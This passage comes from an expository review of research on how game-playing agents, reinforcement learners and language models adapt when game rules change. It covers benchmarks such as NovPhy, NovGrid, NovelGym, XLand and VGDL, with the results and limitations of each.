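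DQN Adapt did poorly on levels where the player had to apply several forces, which the table doesn't show. Its asymptotic performance averaged only 0.11 on those levels, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 on rolling, falling and sliding levels. People scored 0.87 on the levels that needed several forces, which was among their best results. The planner also lowers all the scenario averages. DQN Adapt scored almost nothing on two of the eight novelties, so its 0.59 for rolling means it passed nearly 80% of the rolling levels with the other six.

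### How fair was the comparison?

People had some advantages. Unlike the agents, they could remember earlier trials, and each person played ten different pairings of only eight novelties, so everyone met at least one novelty more than once. They also had reason to expect changes, because they were asked after every level whether something was new. But the learning agents had trained on the same kind of normal levels and were told exactly when the change came.

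No agent took both the informed and the uninformed test, so the study can't show how much worse the learning agents would have done if they had needed to detect the changes themselves. The human results suggest that the effect of noticing a change depends on the level. Players who missed the stronger air current in single-force levels did about as well as those who noticed it. When the air current reversed in rolling levels, players had to change their shot considerably, and those who didn't notice the reversal did worse.

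The adaptation measures also don't account for how well an agent played before the change. Datalab's low scores could reflect poor play in normal levels as much as poor adaptation. Measuring the change in performance, as was done for Atari, would separate the two more clearly, although the scores of agents that fail most normal levels could still drop only slightly.

### What NAPPING does

Retraining a neural network on new levels can disturb parts of its policy that still work. *Rapid Open-World Adaptation by Adaptation Principles Learning* (Xue, Nikonova and colleagues, 2023) introduced NAPPING to avoid this. NAPPING leaves the trained network unchanged and replaces its decisions only in situations where they have begun to fail.

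Suppose an agent always takes a low shot at the nearest pig, and a change to the game makes this shot miss. NAPPING records the situation as the list of numbers that the agent's network feeds into the layer that chooses an action. Whenever the network would choose the failed action again, NAPPING tries a different one. In Angry Birds, it first varies the target, then switches between a high and a low trajectory, then adjusts the aim up or down. It discards actions that destroy no pigs and keeps one that works.

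The replacement may later fail in another level, perhaps because a block obstructs the high shot. NAPPING then records that situation too and searches for a separate replacement. From then on, the agent applies the rule of whichever recorded situation most resembles the current one in the network's representation. This lets the agent reuse a correction in similar levels without applying it everywhere. Naive Adapt stores only one solution at a time, so it fails when different levels need different shots.

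NAPPING evaluates a shot only by its immediate result, which Xue and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation. This may explain why it didn't help on NovPhy's storm levels. The agent has to waste the first bird there, but NAPPING scores a harmless miss no higher than a shot that knocks the round object out of place. DQN's asymptotic performance on these levels was 0.27 without NAPPING and 0.21 with it.

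NAPPING did better on the seven changes from the 2022 AIBIRDS novelty track. Its agents passed just over 90% of levels before a change and fewer than 40% immediately after it, then recovered to around 80% within 40 levels. OpenMIND, the official winner that year, passed more than 80% before a change and more than 40% after it. NAPPING agents returned to their earlier pass rate on every change except one, which added a bone that the player had to destroy to pass the level. NAPPING counts destroyed pigs when it scores a shot, so it may have treated hitting the bone as a failure.

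One of the seven changes doubled the slingshot's height. NAPPING agents coped with this, probably because aiming higher or lower was enough to correct the planner's error. Adjusting the aim in this way can't compensate for reversed gravity.

The same research group developed NAPPING and the altered versions of Angry Birds, so the 2022 comparison lacked the separation between designers and testers that was a goal of SAIL-ON. NAPPING does not, however, contain rules written for particular novelties.

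### Later work

An agent that can revise its model of the physics might overcome the planner's limitation. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski et al., 2023) describes the design behind HYDRA, one of the 2021 entrants. HYDRA plans with an explicit model of how the game works, and when events no longer match the model, it tries to identify what has changed and correct the model. In principle, correcting gravity in the model once would fix every later shot. But in the 2022 comparison, HYDRA's pass rate fell further after a change than the pass rate of another agent that performed similarly on the normal levels.

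The same team, now listed as Pinto, Gamage and colleagues, published NovPhy in a journal in 2024 and still concluded that agents usually adapt more slowly than people. The agents they tested predate current models that can interpret images and text. *DeepPHY* (2025) tests how well such models reason about physics in six environments, including Angry Birds.

NovPhy requires that the old solution fail. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule outside games, to language-model agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Its software, AGNI, examines successful attempts at a task, finds an assumption they relied on and breaks it, for example by making a folder read-only. It then runs the original solution and a revised one, and keeps the altered task only if the original fails and the revised one succeeds. Gamage and colleagues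 had to ensure this in NovPhy by designing each template by hand.

Across seven models, the average success rate was 16 to 31 percentage points lower on altered tasks than on the originals, depending on the set of tasks. On one set, GPT-5.4-mini solved slightly more of the original tasks than Kimi-2.6 (76% against 74%) but far fewer of the altered ones (47% against 61%). GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate on that set's altered tasks (80%), but the comparison favours it because AGNI kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once.

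Singh and colleagues also tested the same models with and without telling them what had changed, a comparison missing from NovPhy. Telling them recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, even though the message did not explain how to respond. When models failed, they had often already encountered evidence of the change. Weaker models tended to repeat the failed approach and give up early, while stronger ones more often worked out the cause and revised their plan.

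## Grid worlds whose rules change during learning

NovPhy and AGNI use only changes that make the old solution fail. Other changes leave the old solution working but make a better one available, and an agent can miss these without its score dropping. To study both kinds, researchers need a game small enough that they know the best solution before and after the change.

In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) built software of the same name that replaces the rules of a MiniGrid game during training. MiniGrid is a collection of small grid worlds in which an agent picks up keys, opens doors and walks to a goal square. The experimenter chooses the episode, or attempt at the game, from which the new rules apply. The agent gets no warning and keeps learning throughout, so it has to recover within the same training run.

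NovGrid comes with 11 ready-made changes. In one, a door that used to open with the yellow key now opens only with the blue one. In another, lava, which used to end the episode without a reward, becomes safe to walk on. The agent can't see either change and has to try the yellow key or step onto the lava to find out. Other changes affect the agent's own actions, for example by requiring it to give the "pick up" command twice. The aim of reaching the goal square stays the same.

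### Barriers, shortcuts and deltas

Balloch and colleagues classify changes by what happens to the length of the best solution.

| Class | Best solution after the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Longer | A door needs two keys instead of one |
| Shortcut | Shorter | Lava on the direct route becomes safe |
| Delta | Same length | A different key opens the door |

"Shortcut" here means a shorter route to the goal, not a misleading cue like the opponent's paddle in Pong.

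We can't tell from the class of a rule change how badly the old policy will do. Swapping the keys is only a delta, but an agent that always fetches the yellow key can no longer get through the door. A shortcut can also break the old policy. If each move now takes the agent two squares, it can reach the goal in fewer steps, but its old sequence of moves will overshoot.

When lava becomes safe, the new route across it is hard to discover because the old route still works. The agent's score doesn't fall, so it gets no sign from its rewards that the game has changed. By this point it seldom tries anything new, and it has learned to avoid lava. A single accidental step onto the lava may not be enough for it to learn the new route, because it earns more only if it crosses to the goal.

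Even then, the gain is small. In his thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch gives the reward for reaching the goal after *t* steps in a grid of height *h* and width *w*:

reward = 1 − *t* / (10 × *h* × *w*)

In an 8 × 8 maze, agents earned a reward of about 0.972 by walking round the lava and 0.991 by crossing it. According to the reward formula, those scores correspond to about 18 and 6 steps, so a route one-third as long raises the reward by only 2%.

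### Reading a learning curve

To show how to measure recovery, Balloch and colleagues trained a PPO agent on a 6 × 6 grid with two keys and a door. They swapped the keys after 500,000 steps and trained the agent for another 500,000. Its learning curve climbs to a plateau, drops almost to zero at the swap and climbs again to a second, lower plateau. Each of NovGrid's four measures describes a part of the curve after the swap.

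| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Score of the old policy on the variant, minus that of random play | 0.05 |
| One-shot adaptive performance | Score after learning from one episode of the variant | 0.22 |
| Adaptive efficiency | Steps until the score levels off | About 300,000 |
| Asymptotic adaptive performance | Level at which the score settles | 0.8 |

The classification helps to interpret the agent's final score. After a delta, the best solution is as long as before, so a fully adapted agent should return to its old score. This agent didn't, so it had not fully adapted. After a barrier, a somewhat lower score may be the best available. After a shortcut, a return to the old score means the agent has not found the shorter route.

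Researchers who compare resilience across studies need to check how each study defines it. Balloch's thesis defines it as the drop from the agent's best score before the change, so a higher number is worse, whereas a higher number is better under the 2022 definition. If an agent's score fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in a game where random play scores 0, its resilience would be 0.05 by the 2022 definition and 0.90 by the thesis's.

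### Which kinds of exploration help?

An agent can adapt only to what it encounters, so how it explores should affect how well it adapts. In the thesis, Balloch compared plain PPO with ten versions that each added a method of exploration. The agents trained on a base game until most runs had mastered it and then faced one of five changes. Four of the changes were in grid worlds, and the fifth increased the thigh length of a simulated walking robot from 0.15 to 0.3 metres.

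The table shows how many million steps five of the agents needed to reach 95% of the best performance on four of the variants.

| Agent | What it adds to PPO | New key | Safe lava becomes deadly | Walls become lava | Longer thighs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | Nothing | 1.50 | 2.56 | 0.65 | 3.40 |
| NoisyNets | Random noise in the network's weights | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 1.69 |
| RE3 | A bonus for visiting varied situations | 1.21 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 4.32 |
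| DIAYN | Practice at a range of distinct behaviours | 1.52 | 3.65 | 0.54 | 1.66 |
| ICM | A bonus for results it predicted badly | 1.57 | 7.58 | 0.77 | 4.18 |

NoisyNets was faster than plain PPO on all four. RE3 was the fastest of all 11 agents on both lava variants in the table, but slower than plain PPO on the robot. Balloch concludes that randomness and varied experience help adaptation most, even though methods that use them learned the base game more slowly.

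These averages include only runs that mastered both the base game and the variant, so a method that usually failed but recovered quickly when it succeeded would look good. The results also varied widely between runs. On the deadly lava, plain PPO's average of 2.56 million steps had a spread of 2.09 million.

Balloch suggests that ICM did badly because it rewards only surprises that result from the agent's own actions, and so might steer the agent away from a change it did not cause. This explanation doesn't fit the grid worlds very well, because a key failing or lava killing the agent does result from the agent's own action.

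The fifth variant, in which deadly lava becomes safe, exposes a flaw in the measure. Six of the 11 agents took exactly 20,500 steps in every run, and they can't all have discovered the new route at the same moment. If the rewards were like those in the 8 × 8 maze, the old route already earned 98% of the best possible score, so an agent that ignored the lava would pass the 95% threshold at the first check. ICM is one of the six, yet Balloch reports that it did not reliably find the shortcut. DIAYN was good at finding the shortcut but took longer on average, at 58,000 steps. The learning curves are a better guide here, because only agents that cross the lava beat their earlier score.

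### Learning from imagined play

A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what happens after each action. It lets the agent practise on imagined episodes, which should reduce the number of real steps the agent needs after a change. Balloch tested two agents with world models against plain PPO. DreamerV2 uses a neural network as its world model and trains its policy entirely on imagined play. WorldCloner, which Balloch and colleagues developed, uses a list of explicit rules and trains on 60% real and 40% imagined play.

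One of WorldCloner's rules might be that the locked door unlocks if the agent stands at it with the yellow key and chooses "unlock". The first time this fails, WorldCloner deletes or narrows the rule. The yellow key then no longer works in its imagined episodes, so the policy soon stops favouring the walk to the door and tries other actions. When the agent happens to bring the blue key, WorldCloner adds a new rule and uses it in the imagined episodes. A neural network usually needs many more examples to make the same correction.

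The table gives the number of real steps each agent needed to adapt, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New key | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 83,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

When the old policy failed, both world models took about half as long as PPO or less. But DreamerV2 never found the route across the safe lava in 2.5 million steps. Its world model still predicted that lava was deadly, so the policy avoided lava in every imagined episode. In the real game the agent kept to the old route, which still worked, so it never collected the evidence that would have corrected the model. PPO and WorldCloner did find the new route, as their final scores of 0.991 confirm. Their exact times are hard to interpret, because the old route should have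 met the 95% threshold here too.

DreamerV2 also needed far more computation, updating its policy 382 million times after the key swap, compared with 1.6 million for WorldCloner. Extra computation may be worthwhile if it saves real steps for a robot, since those are slow and can cause damage, but it may not be in a fast simulator.

WorldCloner had an advantage in this comparison because its rule learner received the type, colour and position of each object as named features, and because its rules suit a small grid where every action has a predictable result. Balloch acknowledges that continuous movement, as in a complex robot, would probably require very many rules.

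Stored experiences can also slow down an agent like Dreamer after a change, because many of them reflect the old rules. Balloch's method, DOPS, selects different experiences to train each part of the agent. The world model learns mostly from new or surprising events. The policy learns from situations whose value the agent estimates well, and the part that estimates value learns from those it estimates badly. When the walking robot's thighs became shorter, an agent with DOPS adapted about 1.5 times as fast as one that chose experiences at random, but no faster than one using an existing method, Curious Replay.

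### Tasks with longer plans

A NovGrid task involves only a few objects. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on a crafting task that takes 13 actions in the right order. The task resembles Minecraft, as did the group's earlier test, NovelGridworlds (2021). The agent mines platinum and diamond, makes a plank and a stick, taps a tree for rubber, trades platinum for titanium and finally builds a pogo stick at a crafting table.

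A planner can solve this task without training. It uses a written description of what each action requires and does to search for a sequence that ends with a pogo stick. If the rules change so that breaking a tree requires an axe, the description is wrong and the plan fails. Goel and colleagues tested a hybrid that follows a plan until an action fails, then uses PPO to learn a way back to a point from which it can plan again. They compared it with a PPO agent that had learned the whole task over 4 million steps and continued training after the change, but they did not score a planner alone.

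| Change | Hybrid: immediate fall in success rate | Hybrid: steps to adapt | PPO: immediate fall in success rate | PPO: steps to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe | 69 points | 68,160 | 100 points | 114,240 |
| Trader deals only from one square away | 50 points | 96,480 | 94 points | 350,880 |
| Fences surround the trees | 41 points | 66,400 | 100 points | 701,760 |
| Crafting table is on fire | 100 points | 252,000 | 100 points | 127,200 |

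The hybrid adapted faster to three of the four changes, probably because it had to learn only the missing part of the task. With the fences, it needed less than a tenth of PPO's steps. Goel and colleagues write that hybrids adapted faster to every change, but in their own results for the fire, PPO needed about half as many steps as the hybrid. Adding ICM tripled PPO's time on the fire variant, so curiosity did not reliably help here either.

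After adapting, all the agents succeeded in at least 92% of episodes, but their solutions were inefficient, which a success rate alone does not measure. The axe was already in the agent's inventory, so the agent needed to do little more than select it. Yet the hybrid took about 117 more steps than before, and PPO took about 63 more. Goel and colleagues define this measure as the old time minus the new time, but they mark lower values as better, so they evidently subtracted the other way to get the published figures.

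A fifth change adds a chest containing every ingredient for the pogo stick. An agent that used it could finish in about four actions. The hybrid ignored the chest because it starts learning only when an action fails, and none did. PPO kept succeeding but saved only three or four steps on average, so it probably seldom used the chest. Its recorded adaptation time was 24,000 steps in every run, which is the shortest training period the test allowed. As with the safe lava, this figure does not measure how fast an agent finds a better solution.

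### Training on many sets of rules

All these agents had learned one set of rules and then had to revise it. Researchers at DeepMind instead trained an agent on so many sets of rules that it learned a general way of working out unfamiliar ones. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes the environment they used, XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a task combines a game, a physical layout and possibly other players.

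DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube might appear in their place. The software can hide all or part of a rule from the agent, which then has to experiment. Some combinations are dead ends because they destroy an object the agent needs.

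The team's agent, AdA, trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 500,000 games with 50,000 layouts. It made up to six attempts at each task and kept its memory between attempts, so the training rewarded it for using early attempts to learn the rules. An automatic curriculum selected tasks that were currently neither too easy nor too hard for it. During tests, the researchers froze its neural network, so it could improve only by using its memory.

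AdA's score rose with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. An attempt lasted at most 40 seconds, or 300 steps, so 13 attempts took fewer than 4,000 steps. The PPO agent in NovGrid needed about 300,000 steps to learn that a different key opened a door. The comparison is loose because the games differ so much, and AdA's speed depended on an enormous amount of training beforehand.

The DeepMind team also compared AdA with people on 30 tasks it had designed by hand. Both improved over repeated attempts, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as people's. The human players reported that the game lagged, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had little chance to learn about them.

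That failure suggests a limit to this kind of adaptation. The 1,000 test tasks were new but came from the same generator as the training tasks. AdA received a description of the goal, and the rules stayed the same across all its attempts at a task. The experiment therefore tests how fast an agent learns unknown rules, but not whether it notices when familiar rules change.

### A public version with hidden goals

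DeepMind did not release XLand, and training AdA took five weeks. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) moves the idea to a much faster, publicly available grid world. It supplies collections of up to 3 million sets of rules and goals, and in the experiments the agent sees neither the rules nor the goal. In one task, placing a blue pyramid beside a purple square replaces both with a red circle, which the agent must then put beside a green circle. If it puts the purple square beside a yellow circle instead, it can no longer win that attempt.

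Nikulin and colleagues trained a simpler agent than AdA, based on PPO with a memory. On the most varied collection, it still played well below the best possible level after a trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA had. They then removed some types of goal from the training tasks and tested agents only on those types, which is a stricter test than using new tasks of familiar types. Even in the simplest collection, the agents did much worse on the removed types than on familiar ones. The software can also change rules between episodes, as NovGrid does, so researchers could use it to test whether training on many rule sets helps an agent cope when known rules change.

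In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) asks whether an agent can prepare for unknown tasks by setting its own. One part of the system searches for situations that are hard to bring about. Another predicts how often the agent would succeed at each after some practice, and the agent trains on those of medium difficulty. In XLand-MiniGrid, agents trained this way adapted better to new goals, rules and layouts than agents that learned from scratch or prepared with DIAYN. Unlike AdA, the agent received no description of the goal or the rules.

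Agents of this kind depend on memory, and researchers often measure what memory contributes by comparing agents with and without it. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, shows how this comparison can mislead. On one fixed XLand-MiniGrid task, picking up a red ball within 32 steps, an agent with memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than one without. But a memoryless agent of the same size that was given the current step number came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory. Most of the apparent benefit of memory came from knowing how much time was left. AdA's inputs already included the time, so this does not explain its improvement from one attempt to the next.

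## Arcade games written as short lists of rules

XLand-MiniGrid makes new tasks by combining ready-made rules. The Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which Tom Schaul and other researchers developed around 2013, lets people write a whole arcade game as a short text and make a variant by editing one line.

### A game in ten lines

In this invented example, the player collects coins while a ghost wanders about.

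```
SpriteSet
  avatar > MovingAvatar
  ghost > RandomNPC
  coin > Immovable
  wall > Immovable
InteractionSet
  avatar wall > stepBack
  ghost wall > stepBack
  avatar ghost > killSprite
  coin avatar > killSprite scoreChange=1
TerminationSet
  SpriteCounter stype=coin limit=0 win=True
  SpriteCounter stype=avatar limit=0 win=False
```

The first part of a game's description lists the objects and how each one moves. The second lists pairs of objects and what happens to the first in each pair when they collide. For a coin and the avatar, the character the player controls, the collision removes the coin and adds a point. The third part sets the conditions for ending the game, so the player wins when no coins remain and loses when the avatar is gone. *General Video Game Rule Generation* (Khalifa, Green and colleagues, 2019) describes a fourth part, which assigns a letter or symbol to each object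 so that designers can draw levels as grids of text.

To make the ghost chase the player, we replace its line with `ghost > Chaser stype=avatar`. To change the goal, we replace the line that counts coins with `Timeout limit=500 win=True`. The player now wins by surviving for 500 steps, and coins are worth points but no longer help the player win. Some edits make the game impossible to win, such as counting ghosts instead of coins, because no rule removes a ghost.

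### Ninety games for people and programs

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) used VGDL games to compare how quickly people and programs learn. The researchers started with 27 base games, ten of their own and 17 from the General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition, in which programs play VGDL games they have not seen before. They made one to four variants of each game by changing its objects, their behaviour or the conditions for winning and losing, for a total of 90 games. Each game had four to six levels with the same rules but different layouts.

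| Base game | Variant |
|---|---|
| Zelda: fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding dangerous creatures | The player needs three keys |
| Aliens: shoot all the aliens while sheltering under a base | The player wins by destroying the base |
| Lemmings: dig a tunnel to lead lemmings to an exit, losing points for each dig | Digging earns points |
| Frogs: cross a river on floating logs | There are no logs, but the player can build bridges by throwing mud |

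Some variants change several things at once. In another version of Aliens, the aliens move three times as fast and shoot six times as often, the base no longer stops their bombs, and the player can fire continuously.

Tsividis and colleagues recruited 300 people, who each played six games, and nobody played two versions of the same game. The variants therefore tested whether people could learn many different games from scratch, not whether someone who knew the base game could adjust to a variant.

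The players saw only coloured blocks, with the colours assigned at random, so they could not recognise an object such as a key by its appearance. The researchers told them which keyboard keys they could use and asked them to work out the rest.

To compare players, Tsividis and colleagues calculated learning efficiency:

efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

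Suppose a game has five levels. A player who completes all five in 1,000 steps averages 0.005 levels per step and scores 1 × 0.005, or 0.005. A player who completes four in 800 steps has the same average but scores 0.8 × 0.005, or 0.004, because one level is unfinished.

The researchers tested two programs. Their own, EMPA, infers a game's rules and uses them to plan. The other, DDQN, is a refinement of the DQN algorithm used in the Atari studies. EMPA was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the 90 games and less efficient on about a third. On 79 games, its efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22 of those.

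In Zelda, people and EMPA could finish every level within 500 steps. DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million. When the player needed three keys, people and EMPA could finish within 2,000 steps, but DDQN took 800,000 to reach the third level.

People usually finished a game within 1,000 steps, when DDQN was still acting mostly at random, so its slowness is unsurprising. Tsividis and colleagues use DDQN to estimate how much a program could gain from human-like knowledge and planning, not as a serious account of how people learn.

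EMPA also matches people only in a loose sense, since a program at a tenth of human efficiency still counts as close. The measure counts moves but not thinking time. The games kept running while people thought but paused for EMPA, which could spend up to 24 hours on each game.

### How EMPA learns a game

EMPA, short for Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent, receives a list of objects, their positions and their collisions instead of a picture. In Zelda, it starts by standing still for 15 steps to see how the creatures move.

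It then looks for rules that explain what it has seen, using Bayes' rule:

P(rules | play) ∝ P(play | rules) × P(rules)

The left side is the probability of a set of rules, given the play so far. EMPA treats all sets of rules as equally likely at first, so it ranks them only by how well they predict the play. With ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets, far too many to check one by one. To reduce the work, EMPA separately infers how each object moves, what each collision does and what ends the game.

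EMPA assumes that a given kind of collision always has the same effect, so it can usually learn a rule from one collision. If the rule later fails, EMPA looks for a condition that explains the exception, such as whether the avatar is carrying a key.

To learn more, EMPA tries to bring together any two types of object that it has not yet seen touch. In Zelda, it plans routes to a wall, the key and the door. Once the avatar has the key, EMPA tests everything again, since the key might let it walk through walls or survive a dangerous creature. It then touches the door and wins. EMPA also tries to remove every object of a type, in case that ends the game.

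EMPA plans a route by simulating sequences of actions under the rules it considers most probable. It gives credit for winning, for partial progress such as collecting one of several diamonds, and for moving closer to an object it needs. It starts with a limit of 1,000 simulated situations and doubles the limit if it keeps failing to find a plan.

EMPA compares each prediction with what happens as it carries out the plan. If its avatar ends up somewhere it did not predict, or a nearby danger moves unexpectedly, it plans again. On the next level, it keeps the rules it learned for the key and door and only has to find a new route.

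EMPA's performance depends on both its exploration and its planning. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its exploration with random actions, it failed badly in games where the player has to complete several steps, such as crossing a busy road, before finding out how to win. When they removed parts of its planner, it could not win any levels in some games.

### Does EMPA start with the answers?

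EMPA represents its hypotheses in VGDL, the language that defines the games, so it doesn't have to discover that objects come in types with fixed behaviour, that only collisions have effects, or that a game ends when the number of some object reaches zero. Tsividis and colleagues also told it which object it controlled and which objects were walls. The experiment therefore shows that a few hundred steps can be enough to choose among suitable hypotheses, but not that EMPA could have come up with those hypotheses itself.

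Tsividis and colleagues reply that people don't start from nothing either. Evolution, childhood and culture have given them ideas about objects, causes and other agents' goals, and EMPA is meant to show how someone with such ideas can learn a game quickly. They add that with more computation EMPA could learn to identify walls and its own avatar, and that programs with less built-in knowledge might eventually perform as well.

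This is a good answer if the aim is to explain fast human learning, but the knowledge in EMPA is much narrower than people's. Suppose an enemy freezes whenever the player stands in the same row. A person could probably work this out, but EMPA could not represent the rule, because it doesn't involve objects touching. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not work as well in games that fit its hypotheses less closely.

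Later programs are meant to remove this limit. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) introduces TheoryCoder, which uses a language model to write the rules as a program. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) explains that EMPA was slow and that VGDL can express only collisions between pairs of objects. A language model can propose a wider range of rules, although it too has a head start, from its training.

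*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) still uses VGDL, but its agent can also take advice. If an earlier player writes that yellow objects are deadly, the agent gives more weight to sets of rules in which they are. Advice helped both people and the agent learn faster, partly because they took fewer risks.

*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which two of EMPA's designers helped write, argues that games written in such languages are often too simple to test current language models well. It also calls for tests to measure how a player's understanding of a game develops, since a score alone does not show this.

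### Noisy actions and faulty predictions

Agents in the GVGAI competition have 40 milliseconds to choose a move and a simulator that shows what each action would lead to, so they do not have to infer the rules. If researchers changed a rule, the simulator would normally change with it, so an agent could plan correctly without learning the new rule.

Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents*, instead altered the rewards and the reliability of actions and predictions. They tested six agents, including winners of the 2014 and 2015 competitions, on four games. Each agent played each game 500 times under normal conditions and under each of five changes:

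- Every action costs a point.
- The simulator reduces future scores by 10% for each step ahead.
- A random action replaces the agent's choice a quarter of the time, in both the game and the simulator.
- The same random actions occur only in the game, so the simulator is too optimistic.
- They occur only in the simulator.

The table shows each agent's average win rate, with its ranking points in brackets. As in the competition, the best agent on each game gets 25 points, the second gets 18, and the next four get 15, 12, 10 and 8.

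| Agent | Normal | Actions cost points | Future scores reduced | Noise in both | Noise in game | Noise in simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 89% (68) | 89% (61) | 81% (78) | 50% (50) | 40% (55) | 64% (63) |
| YBCRIBER | 89% (66) | 95% (80) | 56% (43) | 49% (53) | 47% (58) | 77% (60) |
| Return42 | 82% (59) | 71% (49) | 56% (44) | 51% (63) | 34% (49) | 38% (49) |
| OLMCTS | 82% (57) | 83% (57) | 87% (73) | 75% (83) | 69% (85) | 83% (71) |
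| YOLOBOT | 73% (57) | 73% (58) | 64% (56) | 54% (51) | 50% (56) | 64% (58) |
| RHGA | 78% (45) | 80% (47) | 81% (58) | 54% (52) | 42% (49) | 57% (51) |

OLETS, which ranked first under normal conditions, came last when both the game and the simulator were noisy. OLMCTS, a simple sample program supplied with the competition software, ranked first under all three kinds of noise.

OLMCTS's rise is more convincing than OLETS's last place. With noise in both, OLMCTS's win rate fell by only about 8 percentage points, while the other agents' rates fell by between 19 and 40. OLETS came last partly because of the points system. It finished one point behind YOLOBOT and won slightly more games than YBCRIBER, which came third.

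Pérez-Liébana and colleagues suggest that agents with simple ways of judging a position cope better with noise, and that agents searching for one best sequence of moves depend too much on each move working. The first explanation is incomplete, because RHGA judges positions the same way as OLMCTS but did much worse. The study used only one level of noise and four games, three of which the agents usually won under normal conditions.

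### Why random rules make poor games

Because a VGDL game is a short text, a computer can also write one. In *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL*, Nielsen, Barros and colleagues compared 13 existing arcade games with 130 variants and 400 random games. To make the variants, their software changed each collision rule with 25% probability and kept the original objects, levels and endings.

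The researchers assumed that a good game lets a skilled player do better than an unskilled one. They first tested this by comparing a search program with a player that did nothing. Twelve of the 13 existing games received a perfect score, as did 23 of the 130 variants but only four of the 400 random games. The test is rough. Dig Dug, a commercial arcade game, got only half the maximum score because the search program never won it.

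Most random games fail because their rules don't fit together. The player must be able to reach the goal, the objects named in a rule must be able to meet, and something must make winning difficult. In many of the random games, objects left the screen, some rules never applied, or the player's actions had little effect on the result.

Khalifa and colleagues give an example based on Boulderdash, a game about digging for diamonds. One random rule applies when a wall touches dirt, but neither can move. The player wins by waiting for 800 frames.

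Changing an existing game keeps more of its structure, but a small change can still remove the challenge. In one variant of Boulderdash by Nielsen and colleagues, diamonds stay in place after the player collects them, so the player can stand on one for a second, collecting it repeatedly, and then head for the exit.

Khalifa and colleagues tried two ways of producing better rules for existing levels. One used templates based on common sense about games, such as that an enemy chasing the player should kill the player on contact. The other repeatedly altered sets of rules and favoured those under which a strong program did better than a weaker one, and the weaker one did better than random play.

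The second method also rejected games in which objects were off the screen in more than 30% of frames. For Aliens, the easiest way to meet this requirement was a rule that froze everything, so the search found a shortcut to a good score, much as an Atari agent does when it follows the wrong paddle. When people compared games from this search with those made from templates, they chose the template game in all 14 comparisons where they had a preference. They also preferred games with random rules in six of eight comparisons.

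### Language models on VGDL games

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can play such games when given the rules. At each step, the model receives the rules in English, a map made of text characters and the position of its avatar. It then chooses one action, and it keeps no memory of earlier steps.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini won about 10% of its attempts across 118 games. Li and colleagues then tested nine models on six of the games, with 25 attempts at each. The table compares four of the models with OLETS and a PPO agent.

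| Player | Aliens | Escape | Zelda | Sokoban | RealSokoban | Boulderdash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 44% | 72% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 28% | 60% | 64% | 56% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 96% | 76% | 68% | 4% | 0% |
| OLETS | 100% | 68% | 76% | 24% | 0% | 56% |
| PPO | 64% | 12% | 8% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Models that reason at length before answering did much better than the others. Gemini 3 Flash beat OLETS at Escape and at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. RealSokoban has the same rules but uses human-designed levels, which usually require longer plans.

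Li and colleagues go too far in concluding from the zeros on Boulderdash that the game is beyond current language models. All nine models are older than the strongest now available, and they had to choose each move afresh, whereas OLETS can simulate many moves ahead.

Common mistakes included confusing rows with columns, standing still, and repeatedly walking into walls. Some models also lost track of their avatar when picking up a key changed its symbol. Giving models a record of earlier moves raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 16% to 64% on Aliens but lowered o3-mini from 72% to 40% on Zelda.

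Because the models know the rules, these results measure how well they apply rules rather than discover them. *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (2026) tests whether language models can discover a game's rules without playing it. It gives them records of gameplay and asks them to write the game's VGDL description.

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight reasoning models could discover the rules of 12 VGDL games by playing them. The rules were hidden, and objects were named only by colour. The models could reread the whole game so far, including their own earlier reasoning. The study compared them with 32 people who had played while in a brain scanner.

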